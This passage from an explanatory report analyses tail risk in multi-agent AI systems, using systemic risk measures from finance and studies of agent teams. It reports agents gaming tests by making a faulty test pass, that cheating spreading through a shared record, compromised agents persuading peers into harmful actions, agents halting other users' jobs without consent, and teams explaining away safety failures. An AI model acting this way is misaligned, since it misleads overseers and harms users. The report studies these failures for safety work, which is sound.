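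### Combining outcomes before measuring risk

Researchers studying banking crises faced the same difficulty. According to *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015), the financial crisis showed that measuring each institution's risk separately misses the risk from connections and contagion between them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013) defines systemic risk as the risk that a complex system collapses because of what its individual components do. Moallemi told Columbia Business School that their framework suits any set of agents whose collective behaviour carries risk.

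A systemic risk measure works in two steps. An aggregation function $\Lambda$ first turns everything the components did on one run into a single system loss. An ordinary risk measure $\rho$, such as ES, then summarises that loss over all runs:

$$\rho\big(\Lambda(X_1,\dots,X_n)\big).$$

Testers who use component thresholds reverse the order. They measure each component's risk first and then combine the results, so they lose the information about which outcomes occurred on the same run. The entries $X_i$ need not be losses. In the backup example, $X_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ takes its action and 0 otherwise, and $\Lambda=100\,X_1X_2$.

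The choice of $\Lambda$ can matter more than the choice of risk measure. The hundred components each fail on 0.9% of runs, with a loss of 1 per failure. The losses might add up, or only the largest might count, or the system might absorb up to four failures and lose 1,000 when five or more coincide. Moallemi's slides, *A General Framework for Systemic Risk*, mention levee systems and power networks, where such a threshold seems natural. For example, a levee may cope with one broken pump but give way when several break. The table gives the system's 99% ES under each function.

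| How the failures are related | Losses add up | Only the largest counts | 1,000 if five or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.3 | 1 | 219 |
| Never coincide | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 89 at a time | 89 | 1 | 1,000 |
| All together | 90 | 0.9 | 900 |

The component figures add up to 90 in every row. That total is a valid bound for the first two functions, but the threshold function exceeds it in three of the four rows, even when the failures are independent.

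A simple condition separates the cases. Suppose that several components misbehaving on one run never cost more than the same misbehaviours would cost one at a time:

$$\Lambda(X_1,\dots,X_n)\le\sum_{i=1}^n\Lambda(0,\dots,X_i,\dots,0).$$

As before, any coherent $\rho$ then keeps the system's risk at or below the sum of the risks on the right. The sum and the maximum meet the condition, but the threshold function doesn't, because one failure causes no loss and five cause a loss of 1,000. An operator deciding whether to trust component totals should look for groups of actions whose combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms.

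*Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (2023) requires an aggregation function to be non-decreasing, so that a worse outcome for one component can't improve the total. AI pipelines may violate this requirement, since a component that crashes can stop a run before a later component does something worse. The convexity assumption is easier to drop, because *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) sets out a framework that doesn't need it.

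Financial regulators also have to decide whether to compensate for the system's loss after it happens or give each bank capital beforehand, which may stop the loss from spreading. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) covers both. Its measure of risk is a set, which *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* (2016) describes as all the ways of allocating capital to the institutions so that the system is acceptable.

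Most AI harm has no counterpart to capital, but the idea of a set still applies. In the backup example, suppose the agents act independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. If both act on at most 1% of runs, the system's 99% ES is $10{,}000\,p_1p_2$. An operator who limits ES to 1 can accept 1% for both agents, or 10% for one and 0.1% for the other. Whether 10% is safe for the first agent depends on the second agent's probability, so no certificate for the first agent alone can establish it. Nagaraj and Lee define their risk measure for AI agents as the set of safeguard configurations that keep harm within limits.

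All of this assumes that someone can write down $\Lambda$. Regulators can ask banks who owes money to whom, but there is no comparable record for agents that exchange free text and share files, and their operators may learn which combinations are dangerous only after one has occurred.

### Ways for a group of agents to fail

Lists of known failure modes are a partial substitute. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six. It covers only systems in which one organisation controls all the agents, and starts from the premise that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In one example, a personnel agent that handles new employees has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. The table applies the six failure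 modes to this example, with invented details.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads and grows | A misread job title leads to the wrong access and the wrong salary |
| Communication failure | Agents misread or lose information, or talk in circles | The message to IT omits that the job is temporary |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models share a weakness | The same forged document fools all three agents |
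| Conformity bias | Agents repeat one another's errors instead of checking | Finance accepts an identity because IT did |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent is wrong about what another knows or intends | IT assumes that personnel has checked references |
| Mixed motives | Each agent meets its own goal and the group does badly | Personnel hurries approvals that IT needs time to check |

Monoculture collapse makes losses coincide, which the sum of the ES figures already allows for. The other five failure modes can make that sum too low, because one agent's actions change the situation another agent faces. For example, if the IT agent grants access on the assumption that somebody else has checked the references, testing it alone with checked references won't reveal the problem.

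Reid and colleagues focus on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones. They leave the severity of each failure to the organisation that deploys the system, so their list helps testers decide where to look but gives none of the numbers needed to calculate an ES.

### Consistent answers that contradict each other

Communication failures can be impossible to detect from any one component's output. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four models that each estimated the probability that the largest US IPO by an AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else, so exactly one of the four outcomes had to occur. Each probability was valid on its own, but together they added up to 2.50 instead of 1. No model had the information that the other three questions covered all the remaining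 outcomes.

Such a contradiction can cost money. If four trading agents used those probabilities as prices and each bought a contract that paid 1 dollar if its outcome occurred, together they would spend 2.50 dollars and get back 1 dollar whatever happened.

Kotawala tested 1,876 groups of logically related questions, assigning each question at random to one of four inexpensive models. Before combining the answers, Kotawala adjusted each model's estimates to be consistent across the group, so any contradiction that remained had to come from mixing the models. The combined answers were inconsistent in 94% of groups in which exactly one outcome had to occur, 66% of groups that paired a question with its opposite, 43% of groups linked by "or", and 33% of groups linked by "and".

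Stronger models reduced the size of the inconsistencies more than their frequency. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two large open-weight models, 97.8% of 268 combinations of mutually exclusive outcomes were inconsistent, but the average inconsistency was 39% smaller. The 97.8% figure includes even tiny discrepancies. Kotawala measures the distance from the nearest consistent set of probabilities, and only 43.3% of the combinations exceeded a distance of 0.05. For four outcomes, that distance means the probabilities add up to about 1.10 or 0.90 instead of 1.

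Using one model for every question didn't remove the contradictions either. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, between 22% and 60% of the average inconsistency remained, depending on the type of question. Kotawala also proves that consistent components guarantee a consistent system only if no logical constraint links one component's questions to another's.

Giving the models search results left 20 of 30 groups at least as inconsistent as before. Asking another language model to reconcile the answers helped on average but made 7 of 100 groups worse. A simple calculation removed all the inconsistency. For mutually exclusive outcomes, it usually subtracts an equal share of the excess from each probability. But the calculation requires knowing which constraint applies, which the language models had to infer, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

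Most of the experiment simulated how a system might distribute questions. In a smaller test, a planning model chose which specialist to ask. All 20 groups were still inconsistent, though less so than under random assignment. The practical effect was modest. Bettors who divided their money in proportion to the uncorrected probabilities did worse, but the loss almost vanished with a strategy that itself corrected the probabilities. The result shows that every component can pass an exact test that the system fails, in a setting where the losses are ordinary.

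### When problems spread

Contagion is the interaction with the most obvious effect on the tail. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker or a fault compromises one agent in a large fleet, and the problem can pass along random connections between agents. Let $B$ be the average number of agents that each affected agent infects, which is the average number of connections multiplied by the chance that a connection transmits the problem. In a large outbreak, the affected share $S$ of the fleet solves

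$$S=1-e^{-BS}.$$

The formula comes from the chance that an agent escapes. If a share $S$ of the fleet is affected, an agent has on average $BS$ transmitting connections to affected agents. In a large random network, the chance that it has none is $e^{-BS}$. Agents with none escape, and they make up a share $1-S$ of the fleet, so $1-S=e^{-BS}$.

When $B$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $S=0$, and an outbreak dies out after reaching a negligible share of the fleet. Above 1, a second solution appears, and the affected share grows quickly with $B$, from about 9% at $B=1.05$ to 31% at 1.2 and 80% at 2.

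Nagaraj and Lee then add persuasion as a second route of infection, alongside technical spread through shared passwords or tools. A compromised agent asks another to do something harmful and makes the request look authorised. The second agent works properly and acts with its own legitimate permissions. In their example, $B$ is 0.8 for the technical route and 0.4 for persuasion. Each route alone is below the threshold, but together they give $B=1.2$, and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of agents.

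The effect on ES is much larger than one would expect from the two figures. Suppose that one random agent in a fleet of 10,000 is compromised on 1% of runs, and that each affected agent adds a loss of 1. With the technical route alone, an outbreak affects $1/(1-0.8)=5$ agents on average, so the 99% ES is 5. With persuasion alone, it is about 1.7. With both, an outbreak has a 31% chance of taking hold and then affects about 3,100 agents, so the ES is nearly 1,000. A security team that tested the two routes separately and added the results would estimate an ES of 6.7.

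Adding 0.8 and 0.4 is correct only if an agent reached by either route can infect others by both. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that can pass on a persuasive request but not the technical fault that started it. In that version, a large outbreak requires at least one of the two numbers to exceed 1 by itself, so the example would not produce one. They think the first version usually fits a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. They also assume that connections are random and transmit independently, but real fleets have hubs, such as a coordinator that every agent reads.

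### Agents that defer under stress

Agents may also respond to one another without any infection. Nagaraj and Lee give each agent a loss of its own plus a fraction $d$ of the average loss among its peers, as when agents escalate because others are escalating. If the agents' own losses average $\mu$, the fleet's average loss settles at

$$\frac{\mu}{1-d}.$$

With $d=0.5$, mutual influence doubles the average loss. In a large fleet with independent losses, a constant $d$ doesn't create a tail, because the agents' own losses average out and $d$ only scales up that average.

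The tail appears if $d$ rises under stress. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1, and $d$ is 0.2 on ordinary runs and 0.9 on the 0.5% of runs with bad conditions. The average loss per agent is then 0.125 on ordinary runs and 1 on bad ones. The 99% ES is about 0.56, more than four times the expected loss of 0.13, however large the fleet. This happens even if every agent runs on a different model, so replacing models, the usual remedy for shared failures, wouldn't help.

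Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call this premise a conjecture. The evidence they cite is about deference in general. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding experiment that researchers had earlier run with financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But when told to maximise profit, some models began to follow the crowd. Instructions therefore affect how much agents defer, so an operator has some control over $d$, but a value measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

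### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Experiments from late 2026 give a more direct view of agents influencing each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

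Working alone, 7% of agents running on gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Testing a single agent would therefore have missed most of the cheating, even though the model and its rule against cheating were the same in both settings.

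Unlike in the backup example, the component figures here are wrong, because the agents behave differently in a team than they did in the test.

Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A safety check can also encourage the cheating it fails to catch, even when agents have no example to copy. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted that sentence.

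Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

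These figures look like contagion, but they don't give a reliable value of $B$. Only six of the 191 ordinary agents were neighbours of the planted agent, so it can't explain most of the 11% who cheated in the first round after it. Vaid notes that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. One reason may be that they had seen honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

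The number of accepted cheats an agent could see also had less effect than the contagion model implies. With gpt-5.6-terra, the cheating rate rose from 17% with no accepted cheat in the record to 58% with one and 68% with three. If each cheat had the same independent chance of spreading, three would have raised the rate to about 89%. Some agents probably won't cheat on certain problems, however many examples they see. That would slow an outbreak among gpt-5.6-terra agents, but the cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna reached 96% after a single accepted cheat.

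Behavior differed enormously between models and also depended on the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second network problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results provide little evidence about how often such an episode would begin in a deployed system or how much harm it would do. At least one similar case has been reported outside the laboratory. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an agent taking part in a real cyberattack cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

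### When safety is nobody's task

Dividing a task can also remove a check that one agent would have made. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the result showed which one the agents sacrificed.

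Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, an advanced Anthropic model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator can't predict how a team will do on a task from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team of its copies behaves on another task.

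Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams less often tested the assembled program on real data, and so less often saw that it missed patients. When they did see it, they were more likely to leave the problem to somebody else or explain it away. In the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. This is only a correlation, and it was weaker for the recommender, where it held consistently for one model. The researchers got better evidence by changing how the teams were organised. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, restored much of the lost performance, most reliably when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. Mutual review and group chat didn't reliably help.

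A component test couldn't have found this problem, because each programmer's module might do exactly what the manager asked. The missing work wasn't part of any module. The single agent had sometimes checked the combined result, and dividing the work removed that check from the aggregation function.

Srinivasan and colleagues reported both the average outcome and the worst tenth, and the remedies that raised the average generally improved the worst tenth too. But with about 30 runs for each arrangement, the tenth percentile is roughly the third-worst run, which is much less extreme than the 99% level. They tested only Claude models. An earlier study on Anthropic's alignment blog found a similar trade-off in simulated consultancies and software teams, whose solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical.

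### Agents that work for different people

Agents with separate users can also do badly as a group because their users' requests compete for the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes before a release. It compared one coordinator acting for everybody with teams in which each person had a separate agent. No agent had a harmful goal.

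With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 12%, 2% and 32%. The teams did poorly partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. A test with four agents would have been a poor guide to how sixteen behave, and an even poorer guide to thousands.

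GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in episodes with this interference than in episodes of the same scenario without it. A single system loss can hide the harm because one user's gain offsets the harm to another. An operator who cares about both the group's score and harm to individual users would have to count the interference separately or give it extra weight in the aggregation function.

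More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could also coordinate through patient notes, Opus 5 teams without direct messages booked urgent patients correctly more often than teams with them (81.0% compared with 69.5%). In group orders and bookings, messages often arrived too late. In at least 94% of completed episodes, another agent had sent the relevant request to the agent completing the purchase, but the purchasing agent had the message in its working context in only 47% to 67% of them.

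Paliskara and colleagues built the scenarios to create conflict, and their main scores are averages over ordinary tasks, so the gaps aren't estimates of tail risk. A coordinator also isn't always available when the agents belong to different people. But changing the shared platform was often enough to fix the failures. When the researchers reran group orders and bookings that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 45.5% came out right with no change, and 73.1% came out right when the platform blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages.

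## When does splitting a task make the system safer?

Splitting a task can also remove risk. Small pieces of work are easier to check than large ones, and several agents can do the same piece and vote on the answer. An agent with a small job needs few permissions, which limits the damage it can do. If nothing connects the agents, a failure in one can't spread to the rest.

### Voting on small steps

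Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability 1%, and a single wrong step ruins the result. One agent gets through without an error with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Now let three independent agents do every step and pass on the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three err, which has probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0298\%.$$

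The chance of any error in 1,000 steps is then about 26%.

If a tenth of each agent's errors are common to all three, as in the beta-factor model with $b=10\%$, all three err together on 0.1% of steps, and voting cannot correct those errors. The chance of any error rises to about 71%. Adding voters removes only the errors that coincide by chance.

| Agents voting on each step | Any error, independent agents | Any error, a tenth of errors common |
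|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 99.996% |
| 3 | 26% | 71% |
| 5 | 1% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 63% |

Voting works here only because the task is split. An agent that did the whole task would get it right about once in 23,000 attempts, so even a hundred attempts would probably include no correct answer to vote for.

Correlation doesn't always limit voting this badly. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared conditions push each voter's accuracy below one half. Shared conditions that leave accuracy above one half only increase the number of voters needed to get close to that limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that when there are more than two possible answers, the vote settles on the one agents are most likely to give. Voting can therefore make errors more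 likely on a hard step. If every agent has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, one agent gets the step right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a very large group almost never.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration of voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a separate call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model, the system finished without an error.

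The system kept asking for answers to each step until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one error in the million steps. A lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, cuts that chance to about 0.1%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

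That calculation assumes independent errors. To make errors less correlated, the researchers discarded any answer that was very long or broke the required format, because they took both as signs of a confused model. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some errors were still correlated. One step took 18 rounds of voting because the model often misread which end of a stack was the top and chose an illegal move. The wrong answers disagreed about the resulting position, so their votes were split between two candidates.

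The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because every step has one right answer, the steps are about equally easy, and the researchers supplied the strategy. If the strategy had been wrong, the agents would have voted to carry it out anyway. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and their main experiment tested only carrying one out. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide up multiplication problems, with good results.

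Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested step-by-step voting on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces in each block and 16% with 12. With 13, which takes only 195 moves, it never succeeded. Most steps were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes didn't help. Agents that saw only the current position also couldn't recover from an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé then split the puzzle less finely. When the votes on a step disagreed, they had the model plan eight moves ahead and combined its plans from neighbouring steps, which raised success with 13 pieces to 76%. The hard steps also differed between models, so a mixed group of voters might get past some of them.

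### How team structure affects errors

Many tasks have no single right answer to vote on at each step, so more depends on how agents combine their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, giving each the same total computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with one another. Centralised teams had a coordinator that checked the others' work, and hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let workers message each other.

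The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce. They don't measure how much more often a team fails, so the third column below gives that, using the study's average success rates.

| Structure | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent | Error amplification in the agents' text |
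|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that failures increased by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that a team that fails whenever any of its $n$ members errs fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' largest teams had nine agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. They also found no significant link between error amplification and performance after controlling for other features of the teams. The independent teams didn't vote, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting.

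The type of task made a much larger difference. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. Some teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

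Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Later work questions how firm this threshold is. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the statistical interaction behind it disappears after correcting for results that come from the same benchmark. *PACE* (2026) adds that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains shrink near the top of the scale, which can look like a threshold.

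Newer systems have gained from much larger teams, although these experiments didn't measure error amplification. In *Agensh* (2026), teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours for each of five programming tasks. The average share of tests they passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one task, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024. The larger teams could do more computation in six hours, so teamwork may not explain the whole gain.

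*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents for a design in which agents post findings to a shared store and never wait for one another. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step and posted nothing, the group lost only that agent's contribution. An agent that posts convincing mistakes could do more harm, as Vaid's experiments with cheating in a shared record suggest. All these results are averages over ordinary tasks, so they don't show what happens in the worst 1% of runs.

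### Limiting what one failure can damage

Limiting agents' permissions can reduce tail risk even when the agents make just as many mistakes. Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends 100,000 dollars to a fraudster on 0.5% of runs. Its 99% expected shortfall (ES) is 50,000 dollars. If ten agents replace it, and each can pay out at most 10,000 dollars and loses that amount on 0.5% of runs, the expected loss is still 500 dollars a run. Another option is to keep the limit at 100,000 dollars but require two agents to approve each payment.

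| Arrangement | Chance of any loss | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.5% | 50,000 dollars |
| Ten limited agents, independent | 4.9% | 11,100 dollars |
| Ten limited agents, a tenth of failures common | 4.5% | 15,400 dollars |
| Ten limited agents, all failing together | 0.5% | 50,000 dollars |
| Two approvals, independent | 0.0025% | 250 dollars |
| Two approvals, a tenth of failures common | 0.05% | 5,200 dollars |

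With ten limited agents, losses are more frequent but the ES is lower, unless all the agents fail together. A limit on the shared account caps the ES even then. If the bank blocked payments beyond 20,000 dollars per run, the ES could not exceed 20,000 dollars.

Splitting a task helps because an undivided agent needs every permission the task requires. If one agent both reads web pages and pays invoices, an instruction planted in a page can lead straight to a payment. With separate agents for the two jobs, the one that reads the page can't pay anybody. A spending limit alone isn't a reason to split, because an undivided agent could have the same limit.

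Nagaraj and Lee work out how much this can achieve for irreversible harm. Suppose a shared shock occurs with probability $p$, and a share $g$ of a large fleet has a dangerous permission. Each of those agents then does harm $H$, unless a preventive control of strength $r$, between 0 and 1, stops it. If no harm occurs without the shock, the ES per agent approaches

$$Hg(1-r)\frac{p}{1-c}\qquad\text{for } p\le 1-c.$$

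With $H=100$, $p=0.5\%$ and $c=99\%$, this is 50 if every agent has the permission and there is no preventive control. It falls to 5 if only a tenth of the agents have the permission, or if a control prevents nine-tenths of the harm. The formula leaves out monitoring that detects the action afterwards, because it comes too late to prevent the harm.

The ES falls only if the operator removes the permission rather than concentrating it in fewer agents. If a tenth of the agents take over all the payments and each controls ten times as much money, $H$ rises tenfold and the ES is 50 again. The formula also treats $g$ as fixed. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this assumption fails when agents can talk to one another, since an agent without a permission may persuade one that has it to use it.

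### Drexler's case for bounded services

Eric Drexler made a much broader argument for dividing AI into limited parts in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent pursuing long-term goals. A large collection of services could provide the same abilities, each with a bounded task and limited resources, and some could develop new services. People could also have the services check one another, and make collusion difficult by varying how they train each service and what information it has.

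Meyerson and colleagues make a similar case for their tiny agents. An agent that sees one step of a task is easier to confine and audit, and independent agents working on the same step have little chance to collude. Small models can also do most of the work, which avoids some of the dangers of more powerful ones.

One objection is that people may not want to use AI this way. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that competition will favour systems that choose their own actions, because they will outperform systems that only answer questions. The large teams in *Agensh* organise themselves, which gives up some of the control that fixed roles provide. They perform better as they grow.

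Another objection is that limiting each service doesn't limit what the services can do together. In the earlier example of customer records and outside mail, two agents could together do what neither could do alone. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on controlling how services connect as well as what each one does. A service that develops other services needs particular care, because it can change both.

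### Isolation and its limits

An operator can divide a fleet into $m$ equal blocks with no connections between them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that an outbreak that starts at a single point then reaches at most $1/m$ of its former share of the fleet, because it can't leave its block.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents, each affected agent infects two others on average, and one random agent is compromised on 1% of runs. In those runs, an outbreak takes hold about 80% of the time and reaches about 7,970 agents. If each affected agent adds a loss of 1, the 99% expected shortfall is about 6,350. Splitting the fleet into ten isolated blocks reduces the size of an outbreak to about 797 agents and the expected shortfall to about 635.

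The theorem allows each agent to have as many connections inside its block as it previously had across the whole fleet. The outbreak is far smaller if the operator cuts the connections between blocks and adds no new ones. Each agent then keeps about a tenth of its connections, so an affected agent infects only 0.2 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1.25 agents.

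The cap fails when outbreaks start in several blocks at once. If an attacker compromises one agent in each of the ten blocks, about eight outbreaks take hold on average, and the ES returns to about 6,350. With enough starting points in every block, the attacker reaches nearly all of the original 7,970 agents. Nagaraj and Lee think this threat is realistic because AI lets attackers search for weak points with little effort. A flaw in a shared base model could have the same effect without an attacker, since it can start an outbreak in every block at once.

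The separation between blocks must also stop persuasion. Cutting the technical connections doesn't cap an outbreak if requests can still pass between blocks and persuasion spreads well enough by itself. Full isolation is hard to keep up. In the OpenAI swarm that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the groups couldn't message one another, but OpenAI still passed insights between them, and such a channel could also carry mistakes.

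Isolation can help with stress as well as infection. In the earlier example of agents that defer more under bad conditions, the 99% ES per agent was about 0.56. If the operator divides that fleet into ten groups that don't influence one another, and each group meets bad conditions independently, the ES falls to about 0.22. A market crash that hit all ten groups at once would remove the benefit.

How the agents are connected also matters. In the model in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error initially spreads if $\beta\lambda>\delta$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which it passes along a connection, $\delta$ is the rate at which agents correct it, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections, which measures how easily errors spread through the network. For 17 agents in a ring, $\lambda$ is 2. If the only connections are between one hub agent and each of the other 16,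 $\lambda$ is 4, and if all 17 are connected to one another, it is 16. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.3$, an error dies out in the ring but initially spreads in the other two networks.

This seems to conflict with the finding that centralised teams contain errors best, but the coordinators in that study could stop errors because they checked the work that passed through them. A hub that only relays messages sends errors to everyone.

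### Can merging companies raise risk?

The argument for isolation also appears in finance. Dhaene and colleagues, who argue that a risk measure can be too subadditive, point out that a firewall between separate companies keeps the ruin of one from ruining the other.

Suppose two companies each hold capital of 10. One loses 25 and the other breaks even. If they are separate, the first fails and leaves 15 unpaid, while the second survives with its capital of 10. If they have merged, their joint capital of 20 leaves only 5 unpaid, but both businesses fail. The total loss is 25 either way, but keeping them separate saves the owners 10 at the creditors' expense.

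Dhaene and colleagues prove both results in general. Owners never end up with less when the companies stay separate, and a merger never increases the amount left unpaid to creditors if the merged company keeps all the capital. Creditors can lose more if it keeps less, as in the earlier example of two insurers that merge and release almost half of their capital.

The reply to the objection is therefore that ES correctly compares the same losses before and after a merger, and that the regulator was wrong to allow the release of capital. But this reply doesn't cover contagion. Dhaene and colleagues assume in their calculations that merging leaves the losses unchanged, and note separately that removing firewalls typically makes a breakdown of the whole system more likely. In that case merging changes the losses, and subadditivity doesn't apply to that change.

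A technical firewall that stops one AI agent from reaching another's files can prevent harm. A legal firewall between two companies that run agents determines who pays for the harm, and may leave the victims with less compensation.

### When splitting lowers the tail

Let $p$ be the probability that an undivided system causes a catastrophe. After splitting, a catastrophe can come from a cause that the parts still share, with probability $q$, or from a failure that the split itself creates, with probability $h$. If independent failures practically never add up to a catastrophe, splitting makes one less likely whenever

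$$q+h<p.$$

For the ten payment agents that share a tenth of their failures, $q$ is 0.05%, compared with $p=0.5\%$ for the single agent. Splitting therefore makes a loss of 100,000 dollars rarer as long as the new failures it introduces cause a loss that large on fewer than 0.45% of runs. It doesn't reduce the worst possible loss. That would require a limit on the total that the agents can't override.

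Splitting keeps $q$ low if the parts don't share a model, a data source or an attacker's point of entry, and if voters are right more than half the time, even on the hardest steps. It keeps $h$ low if the work divides naturally, each part has the context it needs, and somebody checks the assembled result. Single agents failed on 43% of the Minecraft tasks and the best kind of team failed on 65%, which shows how large $h$ can be for ordinary failures.

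## Can tests of the parts establish how rare a system failure is?

Whether splitting a task makes a catastrophe less likely depends on probabilities that are all very small. To estimate them, an operator has to test for events that almost never happen.

### What a clean record proves

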